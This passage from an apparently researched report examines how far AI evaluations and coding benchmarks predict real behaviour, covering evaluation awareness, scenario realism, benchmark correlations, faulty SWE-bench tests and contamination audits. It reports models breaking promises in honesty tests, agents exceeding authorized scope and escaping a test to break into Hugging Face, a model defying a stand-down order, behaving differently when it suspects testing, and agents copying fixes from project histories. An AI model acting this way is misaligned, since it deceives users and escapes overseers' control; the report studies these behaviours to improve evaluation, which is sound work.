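| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second honesty test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

This is good evidence that what the documents said each party wanted affected promise-breaking, since the two late copies differed in nothing else. But 87% is not the rate at which o3 breaks promises to its users, because the task left no honest way to succeed and the extra training changed the model. Both sets of documents made the early copy break promises much less often than before, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent.

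The finding carried over from toy models to one real training run, but the tests were still short, constructed tasks. Under the weakest-link rule, a claim about o3's users would get the grade of the missing step, from those tasks to production use. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) as evidence of a related danger, that training a model on overt cheating can make it misbehave on prompts unlike those in training.

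### Comparing versions

Developers also use constructed tests to see whether a new model is better than the last. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its authorized scope. OpenAI reported that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

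With a reasonable number of attempts, that difference is far too large to be chance, so it supports the claim that Astra does better on this test. The zero is harder to interpret. If a model fails in none of n independent attempts, its true failure rate on the test could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, or about 1% after 300 attempts. More attempts would lower this limit, but only for the situations in the test. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and that readers should consider such results together with the findings on evaluation awareness. According to Forkast, the evaluator Apollo Research found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

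### When a model recognizes the test

Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers it would prefer everyone to be honest about what was happening. Such evaluation awareness weakens reassuring results most, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave well for that reason. If it misbehaves despite the suspicion, the behaviour still occurred, although the model may have treated the scenario as fiction.

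In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. The researchers found no sabotage. But Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. A pre-release version of Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases, respectively. Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it.

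Counting such remarks gives a lower bound on awareness, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Asking a model to tell test transcripts from real ones gives something closer to an upper bound, because a model may spot the difference when asked without having considered it during the test. Summerfield and colleagues similarly object that sorting transcripts is different from recognizing one's own situation.

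It is less clear how much awareness changes behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned testing too often. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which stated awareness had only a limited effect on behaviour. The effect may also depend on what the model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) recommends that evaluators report awareness separately for each purpose the model has in mind, because these affect behaviour differently and a single rate hides the differences. A high awareness rate is a reason to doubt a clean result, but it doesn't show how the model would have behaved without that awareness.

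### Realism of the task and realism of the environment

Souly and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model may suspect it is being tested. The task itself may be suspicious, such as a request to retrain the model doing the work, or the environment may be unconvincing, with odd tools or users who don't write like users. Better simulation can fix the environment, but suspicion of the task may be unavoidable because developers want to test dangerous situations before any model encounters them in real use. This matters less if the task would arouse the same suspicion in real use, since the test would still be representative.

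*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* separates the realism of the task from the realism of the environment. It uses Petri, a tool in which one model simulates the users and tools around another. The researchers took 50 real coding sessions, gave Petri the user's first message from each, and had it re-create the rest. The tasks were real and mostly mundane, so any difference in realism had to come from the environment. The tested model then saw each re-creation beside its original and judged which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons that the re-creation wins, so 50% would mean the model can't tell them apart.

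The researchers tried two improvements. In critique refinement, a copy of the tested model criticizes each simulated action and the simulator revises it. The second improvement runs the tested model inside a real coding product, such as Claude Code. Critique refinement raised the win rate by 11 to 26 percentage points across four models, and the real product raised it by 6 to 16 points on three of them. But neither method reached 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, so these models still picked out the real session more than 80% of the time. In the earlier study by Souly and colleagues, models were right at most 62% of the time on ordinary coding tasks. The methods and transcripts differ, but the comparison suggests that simulators may be falling behind the models they test.

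Scenarios designed to provoke misbehaviour, in which the task can also arouse suspicion, had low win rates against a mixed set of real transcripts.

| Model | Ordinary Petri | With critique refinement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Greater realism increased concerning behaviour in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but decreased it in GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the model monitors emissions at a power station. In the less realistic version, GPT-5.5 found evidence of falsified reports, was ordered to stand down, and alerted the regulator anyway. In the realistic version, there was no such order, no report was being falsified, and the plant manager could be contacted. GPT-5.5 raised one authorized alert and left the remaining decisions to management. In another scenario, Sonnet 4.6 is the shopping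 assistant for a drug marketplace. It refused blunt requests for drugs, but when the instructions and the customer sounded ordinary, it searched and returned a ranked list of sellers, then stopped itself a turn later.

A contrived scenario can therefore overstate misbehaviour in one model and understate it in another, so no single correction for the lack of realism will work for every model. The more realistic versions also changed the situation, so evaluation awareness isn't the only explanation. For GPT-5.5 in particular, the simulator followed its instructions less closely as it became more realistic, and its score for following them fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The power-station test no longer included the order to stand down that had provoked the behaviour, so GPT-5.5's restraint there doesn't show how it would respond to such an order in a real plant.

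## How far proxy benchmarks predict other abilities and usable work

A proxy benchmark is useful only if its scores predict what people want to know. The easier way to check is to run many models on many benchmarks and see which scores rise and fall together. A more direct way is to take work that passed a benchmark's tests and ask the people who would use it whether it is good enough. Researchers have done both, and for coding, the direct check measured a gap between passing the tests and being good enough to use.

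### Benchmarks with different names

If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal, based mostly on how its creators described it. They dropped eight benchmarks that ranked the models unreliably, then calculated a rank correlation for every pair of the rest. The correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

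Capability benchmarks with different labels often correlated as strongly as those with the same label. Summarization was the only exception. The researchers also tried to predict individual answers, giving each model either one ability score for a pair of benchmarks or a separate score for each. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, separate scores improved the predictions by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. By this test, a reasoning benchmark differs no more from a knowledge benchmark than from another reasoning benchmark.

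Safety benchmarks with the same label, whether bias, refusal or safety detection, often gave conflicting results, and some correlations were near or below zero. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof of bad design, since "bias" may cover several things that needn't be correlated. They also found a clear separation between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks. Some researchers built the over-refusal benchmarks to catch models that turn down harmless requests, which ordinary refusal benchmarks can't detect. Models that scored high on refusal tended to score low on over-refusal, so the method can detect real differences between benchmarks.

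Scoring format also mattered. Some benchmarks use multiple choice, some compare a free answer with a fixed one, and some use a language model as a judge. When the researchers predicted how similar two benchmarks' rankings would be from both shared label and shared scoring format, format had about twice the effect (0.275 against 0.138). Part of what looks like a common ability may therefore be skill at a particular test format, or at giving answers that a particular kind of judge scores highly.

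Individual benchmarks can also measure something other than what their names suggest. BBQ is meant to measure social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. The models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in commercial model releases, and an improvement in it may mean only that the new model reasons better.

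### One general ability or several

Strong correlations between different benchmarks suggest that one general ability lies behind most of them. In *One Capability or Many?*, the Oxford researcher Zhu (2026) looked for this ability in a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests every model in the same harness. The July 2026 data cover 12 benchmarks. Four are "economic", meaning their creators intended them as proxies for paid professional work or for long tasks with tools. Zhu used the 96 model configurations with all 12 scores, counting one model at two reasoning settings as two configurations. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79.

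Zhu tested whether the economic benchmarks measure something distinct from the other benchmarks, and set the tests and thresholds before the analysis. One test used factor analysis, which explains correlated scores by a smaller number of hidden quantities called factors. Zhu kept a factor only if it accounted for more variation than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. The second factor had to account for as much variation as 1.57 benchmarks, but it accounted for only 0.91. Zhu therefore kept only one factor, and the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one.

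In the other test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors. For the economic benchmarks, the average accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores and the three factors for 81%. The improvement is small but probably not due to chance, since its 95% interval excludes zero. This suggests that the benchmarks contain some information that a single average misses. The factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight non-economic benchmarks, so this extra information isn't specific to the economic benchmarks.

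The tests give different results partly because they differ in how large an effect must be to be detected. With 96 rows, a factor has to be large to stand out from random data, while a slightly better prediction can still be statistically clear. The predictive result also varied by method, holding for linear methods, which predicted best, but reversing for methods based on decision trees. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors, so the test can't show whether economic benchmarks as a group add anything to academic ones.

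Other researchers have found different numbers of abilities. Zhu cites one study that found three factors in 27 tasks and another that found eight in 44 benchmarks, and notes that the count depends on both the data and the rule for keeping a factor. There may be no correct number of abilities that is independent of the method.

### Two ways to read the correlations

These results could be good news for people who rely on benchmarks. If models that do well on one test mostly do well on others, even a narrow test is informative about abilities it doesn't cover. For example, an average of eleven scores predicts most of the variation in a twelfth.

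A less favourable reading is that the benchmarks fail to distinguish between abilities. The scores may rise together because of shared formats, shared exposure to public test material, or the general improvement of newer models. Release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor. On this reading, a "reasoning" score would add little to a "knowledge" score, and neither name would describe well what the test measured. High correlations fit both readings, and Desai and colleagues' comparison of concepts can't show which is right because, as they acknowledge, it doesn't remove the effect of general ability.

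Almost any of these benchmarks will correctly show whether this year's best model is better than one from 2024. The choice of benchmark matters more to a buyer with a shortlist of current models, because those models differ much less in general ability.

The effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose each score is the sum of a general part with variance 0.79 and an independent part, specific to the benchmark, with variance 0.21. Two benchmarks then correlate at 0.79. If the models on the shortlist vary only half as much in general ability, the variance of the general part falls to a quarter, or 0.1975, and the correlation becomes

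0.1975 / (0.1975 + 0.21) ≈ 0.48.

Zhu cites a similar result from real data. When Kearns adjusted the scores on an older leaderboard for model size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Correlations across all models therefore exaggerate how well a benchmark will separate similar models.

Predicting performance on tasks that look different from the benchmark is a better test of the optimistic reading. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran 23 open models on four well-known commonsense benchmarks and on eight other tasks that should need common sense, such as recognizing sarcasm, understanding indirect requests and working out what someone falsely believes. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places on average. A benchmark's top three and a task's top three typically had only about one model in common.

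Commonsense scores improved predictions for an unfamiliar family of models on some tasks, most consistently on false beliefs and on a task about tracking physical changes. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that these two most resemble the commonsense benchmarks. No correlation remained statistically significant after they adjusted for model size, model family and scores on unrelated benchmarks, but with 23 models, an effect would have had to be large to reach significance.

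This evidence counts against the idea that general ability makes a score on one task predict scores on any related task, but it is weaker than it looks. Some of the tasks were very short (one had 31 questions), and random error in short tests lowers correlations. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the researchers compared the probabilities of fixed answers instead of having the models write their own.

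Gevers and Daelemans also tested repaired versions of the four benchmarks, which they and other researchers had made earlier by removing or rewording bad questions. Most ranked the models much as the originals did, and none was a consistently better predictor. A reworded version of WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous pronouns and other references, was much worse, correlating with the false-belief task at 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original. Removing faulty questions makes a test fairer, but researchers need separate data to show whether it also makes the test a better proxy.

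Benchmark creators can collect such data themselves. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which tests language models in simulated worlds, reports that its scores track real-world forecasting scores better than general capability alone does. The comparison with general capability is important because almost any benchmark would show some correlation with real-world forecasting.

### What benchmark creators report

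Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences up to 2024.

| What the paper does | Share of the 445 |
| --- | --- |
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gives some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares it with other benchmarks of something similar | 35.2% |
| Compares it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
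| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

A definition doesn't always settle what a benchmark measures. Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned a contested concept, such as "harmlessness", that has many definitions or no clear one. The 53.4% figure is also generous, because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer than a third of the papers included a comparison with a more realistic setting, which comes closest to evidence of transfer.

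The review's assessments contain some error. Two experts independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A difference of a few points between two rows of the table therefore means little, but statistical tests are clearly rare.

The choice of questions can also limit what a score predicts. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam's writers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers. SWE-bench is similarly limited to problems whose human fixes came with tests. Problems that are easy to test may be clearer than the rest of a programmer's work.

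Such weaknesses can have legal consequences. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that benchmarks have a role in the EU AI Act, including in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. But a benchmark can be good without a validation study or bad despite careful construction, as the leading coding benchmarks show.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

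OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to fix an earlier benchmark. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Limits of the models or flaws in the benchmark could have caused the remaining failures.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one problem is to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. Its tests import a function called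 get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One human fix dealt with three separate issues, but the description given to the model covered only one, and the model had to pass the tests for all three.

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 hard problems that OpenAI audited, which makes about 82 faulty problems out of the benchmark's 500, or 16%. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* incorrectly reported it as a share of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier put the error rate between 5% and 10%. The true rate is probably above 16%, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems. OpenAI also chose problems that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that are too strict and miss tests that are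 too lenient.

A model that solved every problem except the 82 faulty ones would score about 84%. Scores near or above that level are hard to interpret as skill, because a model can pass some of the faulty problems only by guessing or remembering an unstated detail.

OpenAI also found signs that models had memorized problems and their fixes. It had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. GPT-5.2 reproduced one human fix exactly from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of a problem and its fix when given only the problem's ID. This contamination makes the effect of faulty tests worse. In one problem, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't call for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version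 of the software had introduced that parameter.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and stopped reporting them. The examples in its audit prove that models had seen some of the problems, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points this added to any score. The Decoder noted that OpenAI may also have had a strategic reason, since the label "contaminated" casts doubt on rivals' results. But the audit also found evidence of exposure in OpenAI's own model, and other people can check its examples.

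In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail with audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks and a second score on a cleaner subset of problems. The second score would be especially useful for comparing models. If two models were five points apart on all 500 problems but scored the same on the sound ones, the gap would come from the faulty ones.

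### The replacement and its audit

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which Deng, Da and colleagues (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025) designed to be harder and more resistant to contamination. Its 1,865 problems come from 41 projects, and some could take a professional hours or days to solve. GPT-5, the best model when the benchmark was released, solved 23.3% of the problems. Top models at the time scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*.

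Within eight months, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. By July 2026, OpenAI had audited this benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the results. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious problems. AI agents then investigated these by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken problems (27.4% of the public set). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged problem and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes a separate audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of problems unsolvable.

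Many of the faults resemble those in SWE-bench Verified. In one problem, the examples in the description have one space before a vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that follows its instructions exactly will fail. Misleading descriptions like this one lower scores, as do strict tests and missing requirements. Tests that check too little raise scores, because incomplete fixes can pass. The engineers chose insufficient testing as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

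If the engineers were right, about 25% of the problems (34.1% minus 9.4%) had a main fault that made them unfairly hard, so a model that passed all the others would score about 75%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some problems whose requirements, in the engineers' view, it could not fairly have known. Some of these passes may have been good guesses about a project's habits, and reviewers may have judged some problems too harshly. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives another possible reason. Artificial Analysis had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

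The faults were there from the start, so they can't by themselves explain the rise from 23.3% to 80.3%. Unless models came to rely far more on copying and memory in those eight months, much of the rise was probably real improvement at this kind of task. The faults matter more for small differences between top models. Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another benchmark, DeepSWE, in mid-June, and The Decoder reports that the change reordered Artificial Analysis's ranking of coding agents.

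### What maintainers accept

In March 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied whether patches that pass sound tests are good enough to use, which neither audit covered. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each patch, and they accepted it or requested changes as they would in their normal work.

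Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes. All 47 had passed the tests, and the projects had merged them, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% acceptance gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment.

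Together, the two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of problems and that maintainers accepted its patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers therefore accepted roughly 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human fixes.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. It also relies on only 47 human fixes, so their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Recalculating with those two rates gives gaps of about 16 and 30 points, so the gap very likely exists, but its size is uncertain.

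Maintainers rejected some passing patches because they were badly written or ignored the project's standards, and others because they broke other code or did not fix the problem. A patch that passes without fixing the problem shows that the tests were too lenient, a fault that OpenAI's audit of hard problems was likely to miss. When METR also counted patches that maintainers judged to be more than 80% of the way to acceptable, scores were still about half of the automated ones, so minor complaints don't account for most of the gap.

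Models with similar test results could still differ in code quality. In this sample, 61 of GPT-5's patches and 60 of Claude Opus 4's passed the tests, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality. A team that cares about readable code could not have learned this from the automated score.

Each agent in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, so it doesn't claim the gap shows that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Other features of the study could also have affected the result.

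| Feature of the study | Likely effect on the AI patches' adjusted score |
| --- | --- |
| One attempt, with no response to reviewers | Lowers it |
| METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected | Lowers it slightly; in a check of 27 problems, maintainers accepted such a patch for one |
| Reviewers may have recognized the original human fixes | Lowers it, by raising the human baseline |
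| METR told reviewers to ignore missing tests | Raises it |
| Reviewers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks | Unclear |

The study is less informative about the trend. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but this difference was not significant at the 5% level. It shrank when METR included only models that were the best available at their release, and it reversed for scikit-learn.

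The size of such a gap also depends on what the reviewers require. In METR's *Research Update* from August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of attempts at 18 problems from two other large projects. METR's own staff reviewed 15 of the patches, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge. This time they counted missing tests and documentation against a patch, and all four passing patches had inadequate tests. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of those four, about a third of the average time the original developers had spent on a problem. A patch that maintainers would reject can therefore still save work, although an estimate from four patches is very rough. Measuring how much time agents save in practice requires trials with working developers.

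METR's March study is paired evidence for the claim that an agent writes code maintainers would accept, because it compared benchmark grades with maintainer reviews of the same patches. It covers three well-kept open-source projects and models that were at least five months old when it appeared. Subtracting 24 points from a current model's score would be another transfer claim, since it would assume that the gap is the same for newer models, other harnesses and other projects. METR warns that more recent models might give different results.

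## What private held-out sets protect and what they leave open

Some models can recite the published fixes for problems in SWE-bench Verified. A model can't have memorized a question that its developer never saw, so a high score on a private held-out set is better evidence of skill. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite an early sign of how much memorization can affect scores. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, GPT-4 solved all ten easy problems from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones.

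Secrecy also affects how developers try to raise their scores. A developer that has the questions may find it easiest to train on them or on close copies, while one that knows only the subject has to improve across all of it. Truong and colleagues draw on economic theory here. In a model by Ederer and colleagues, an employer announces two possible ways of weighting a worker's results and then picks one at random, so the worker has to put effort into everything. This can work better than any fully open scheme if the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about which tasks are easy. These results are theoretical and don't come from observing AI developers.

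Private tests take a lot of work to make. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems that experts wrote for Meta. Each problem took about 11 hours to draft, solve, prepare for grading and review, for a total of roughly 9,000 hours. Keeping the problems secret takes further work, because many leading models run only on their developers' servers. An evaluator has to send every question there in full, and the developer could keep a copy. Patel and colleagues have agreements that forbid providers to train on the data, but an evaluator can't easily confirm that a provider has complied. Truong and colleagues conclude that evaluators need to keep replacing hidden questions or limit how often they test models on them.

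### Five ways an answer can reach a model

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five types of contamination by what reaches the model and when.

| Type | What reaches the model | Example | Main remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | The test item, in any wording | Training data include a public benchmark and its answers | Keep the items secret |
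| Derivative | The material behind the item | A private genetics test draws on published case reports | Use unpublished sources, or questions that no single source answers |
| Temporal | The later outcome | A model must predict which gene causes a disease, but its training data report the discovery | Ask about things still unknown when the training data end |
| Distributional | Many similar items | A model solves new word problems of a familiar kind but fails when names or numbers change | Vary the items and compare the scores |
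| Acquired | The answer, during the test | An agent finds the fix in a project's record of past changes | Remove answers from the environment, block the internet and review transcripts |

Direct contamination includes training on reworded copies of test questions, which searches for matching text don't catch. In a study by Yang and colleagues, cited by Angulo and colleagues, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on such copies reached GPT-4's level.

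Angulo and colleagues argue that holding items out prevents only direct contamination, in which a model trains on the benchmark itself. Deng and colleagues divided SWE-Bench Pro into a public set, a held-out set of 858 problems from other open-source projects, and a commercial set of 276 problems from the private code of 18 startups. The held-out problems are secret, but the code is public, so a model could have read a project's fix during training without ever seeing the benchmark. This would be derivative contamination. Deng and colleagues chose projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. They expected this to deter AI companies from training on the code, but a licence can't guarantee that none did. The commercial set does prevent derivative contamination, but only because the code behind the problems is private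 too.

New test items can still follow familiar patterns. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports that agents solved 22.96% of newer tasks from projects already in SWE-bench, compared with 18.89% of those from other projects, and suggests overfitting as the reason. Memory of the original items can't explain this difference, but familiarity with the projects or a difference in difficulty might.

The argument is clearly right about temporal contamination, since hiding a question about a discovery doesn't remove the discovery from the scientific literature. It is slightly too strong for acquired contamination, because an agent with web access can't look up an answer key that nobody has put online. Secrecy therefore blocks the simplest kind of cheating by search, but the agent can still find the source material or an answer that someone left in the test environment.

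### Comparing public and private scores

If a benchmark has a public part and a private part, evaluators can check whether models do suspiciously well on the public one. GIM has 615 public and 205 private problems. Patel and colleagues estimated the ability of 47 model configurations separately on each part, and the two sets of estimates correlated at about 0.97. The median difference was 0.13 on a scale where the leaderboard spans about 3, and no model showed the systematic public advantage that contamination would produce.

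However, all 820 problems were still private when the models took the test, so the result shows only that the two parts measure nearly the same thing before anyone has seen either. It can't show that publishing problems is harmless, but it makes GIM a good baseline. If later models do better on the public part than on the private part, exposure will be a likely reason. Even an advantage shared by every new model would be visible, as long as nobody re-estimates the problems' difficulty using models that have seen them.

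Patel and colleagues plan to review any model whose public and private estimates differ by more than twice the standard error of the difference. That threshold looks too low. The margin of error on the full benchmark is about ±0.05, which implies standard errors of roughly 0.03 for the public part and 0.05 for the private part, so the threshold is about 0.12. About half of the uncontaminated configurations exceed it. The spread of differences among these configurations is a better guide, and 95% of them differed by no more than about 0.45.

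SWE-Bench Pro shows a gap between public and private scores. On Scale AI's results page for the benchmark, Deng and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% on the public set to 17.8% on the private commercial set, and GPT-5 from 23.1% to 14.9%. The commercial set has only 276 problems, so each drop has a margin of error of about 5 points. GPT-5's drop is probably real, but Opus 4.1's could be due to chance.

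Even a real drop might not come from contamination, because the startups' code may be harder to work with. Comparing scores on the public set and the 858 held-out problems would be a better test for direct contamination, since both sets come from open-source projects and Deng and colleagues built the held-out set to mirror the public one. But Scale doesn't publish held-out results on its leaderboards.

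In more recent scores, the drop from the public set to the commercial one also varies widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 fell only from 51.9% to 47.1%, but Opus 4.5 fell from 45.9% to 23.4%, according to figures that the software vendor Morph relayed in June 2026 from the leaderboards of Deng and colleagues. GPT-5.4 came first on the public set and third on the commercial one. If the commercial code were equally hard for every model, the two versions of Opus should have fallen by similar amounts, and the difference is too large to be chance. Exposure could explain it, but so could the harness, because Scale ran the two versions in different harnesses on the public set.

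A company that wants an agent for its own private code can use the commercial score without knowing why it is lower, because startup code is closer to the code the agent would work on. But the difference between the two scores doesn't measure contamination.

### Auditing with rewritten questions

Most benchmarks have no private part, so auditors often rewrite the public questions and see whether models do worse. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, give a careful version of this method. They write two new forms of each question, with the same numbers, facts and answer, and calculate

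public-form advantage = accuracy on the original − average accuracy on the new forms.

A positive result may mean only that the new forms are harder. To allow for this, the auditors also write unpublished control questions, rewrite them in the same way, and measure the same difference. No model can have seen a control question, so any gap between the two forms comes from the rewriting. The auditors subtract this gap from the public-form advantage and add a margin in case rewriting affects the two sets differently.

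Opoku and Banahene audited five open models on 200 school arithmetic questions from GSM8K and 200 science questions from ARC, and found no advantage suggesting that the models had already seen the questions. The audit could easily have missed one, because its rule for declaring contamination would have detected a planted 10-point advantage in only 5% of arithmetic audits and 11% of science audits.

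They then contaminated four small models on purpose by training each one, in four separate runs, on 100 of the arithmetic questions in their original wording. Another 100 questions served as a comparison. Accuracy on the leaked questions rose by 25 points relative to the comparison questions, and accuracy on unseen rewritten forms of them rose by 19 points. An audit that compares original questions with rewritten ones would therefore measure an advantage of only 6 points and miss about 76% of the effect. The 95% interval for that share runs from 50% to 113%, so such an audit might detect no advantage.

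On the science questions, one model gained 49 points on the leaked wording and 51 on forms that changed the question but kept the answer options. The audit would have missed the leak, because the model could recognize the correct option in both forms. Rewording the options as well cut the gain to 24 points.

The experiments used models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and a concentrated, deliberate leak, so the shares may differ for large models whose training data included a benchmark once among trillions of words. But they show that a clean result from rewritten questions is weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the originals.

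### Rankings and absolute scores

How much contamination matters depends on the claim. Someone choosing between two models needs only the ranking to be right, so contamination that raises both scores by a similar amount does no harm. But a claim that an agent can fix 80% of a certain kind of bug requires the score itself to be right.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, used existing results for 47 open models on four benchmarks, including GSM8K and ARC, to compare each model's rank on the original questions with its rank on paraphrases. The rank correlation was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Only three of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed an advantage that two separate checks confirmed.

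The method can detect a large leak that affects some models more than others. When Xiao and Cheng added models that researchers had trained on the test questions, one of these models fell 17 places on GSM8K after paraphrases replaced the original questions. In a simulation, the ranking didn't change much until some models had an unfair advantage of about 16 points.

But the method compares models with one another, so it can't detect inflation that all of them share. The rankings would have matched just as well if none of the 47 models had seen any of the questions, so the finding that contamination "inflates scores" comes from earlier research, not from this comparison.

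Opoku and Banahene's experiments also weaken the finding about rankings. If most of the benefit of a leak carries over to paraphrases, the paraphrased leaderboard is contaminated too. The smallest advantages Xiao and Cheng could detect on the original wording were 3.4 to 5 points. If only 24% of a leak's effect is specific to that wording, as in the arithmetic experiment, those limits correspond to total effects of about 14 to 21 points. This is a rough conversion between very different models, but an unequal advantage of that size could reorder a leaderboard.

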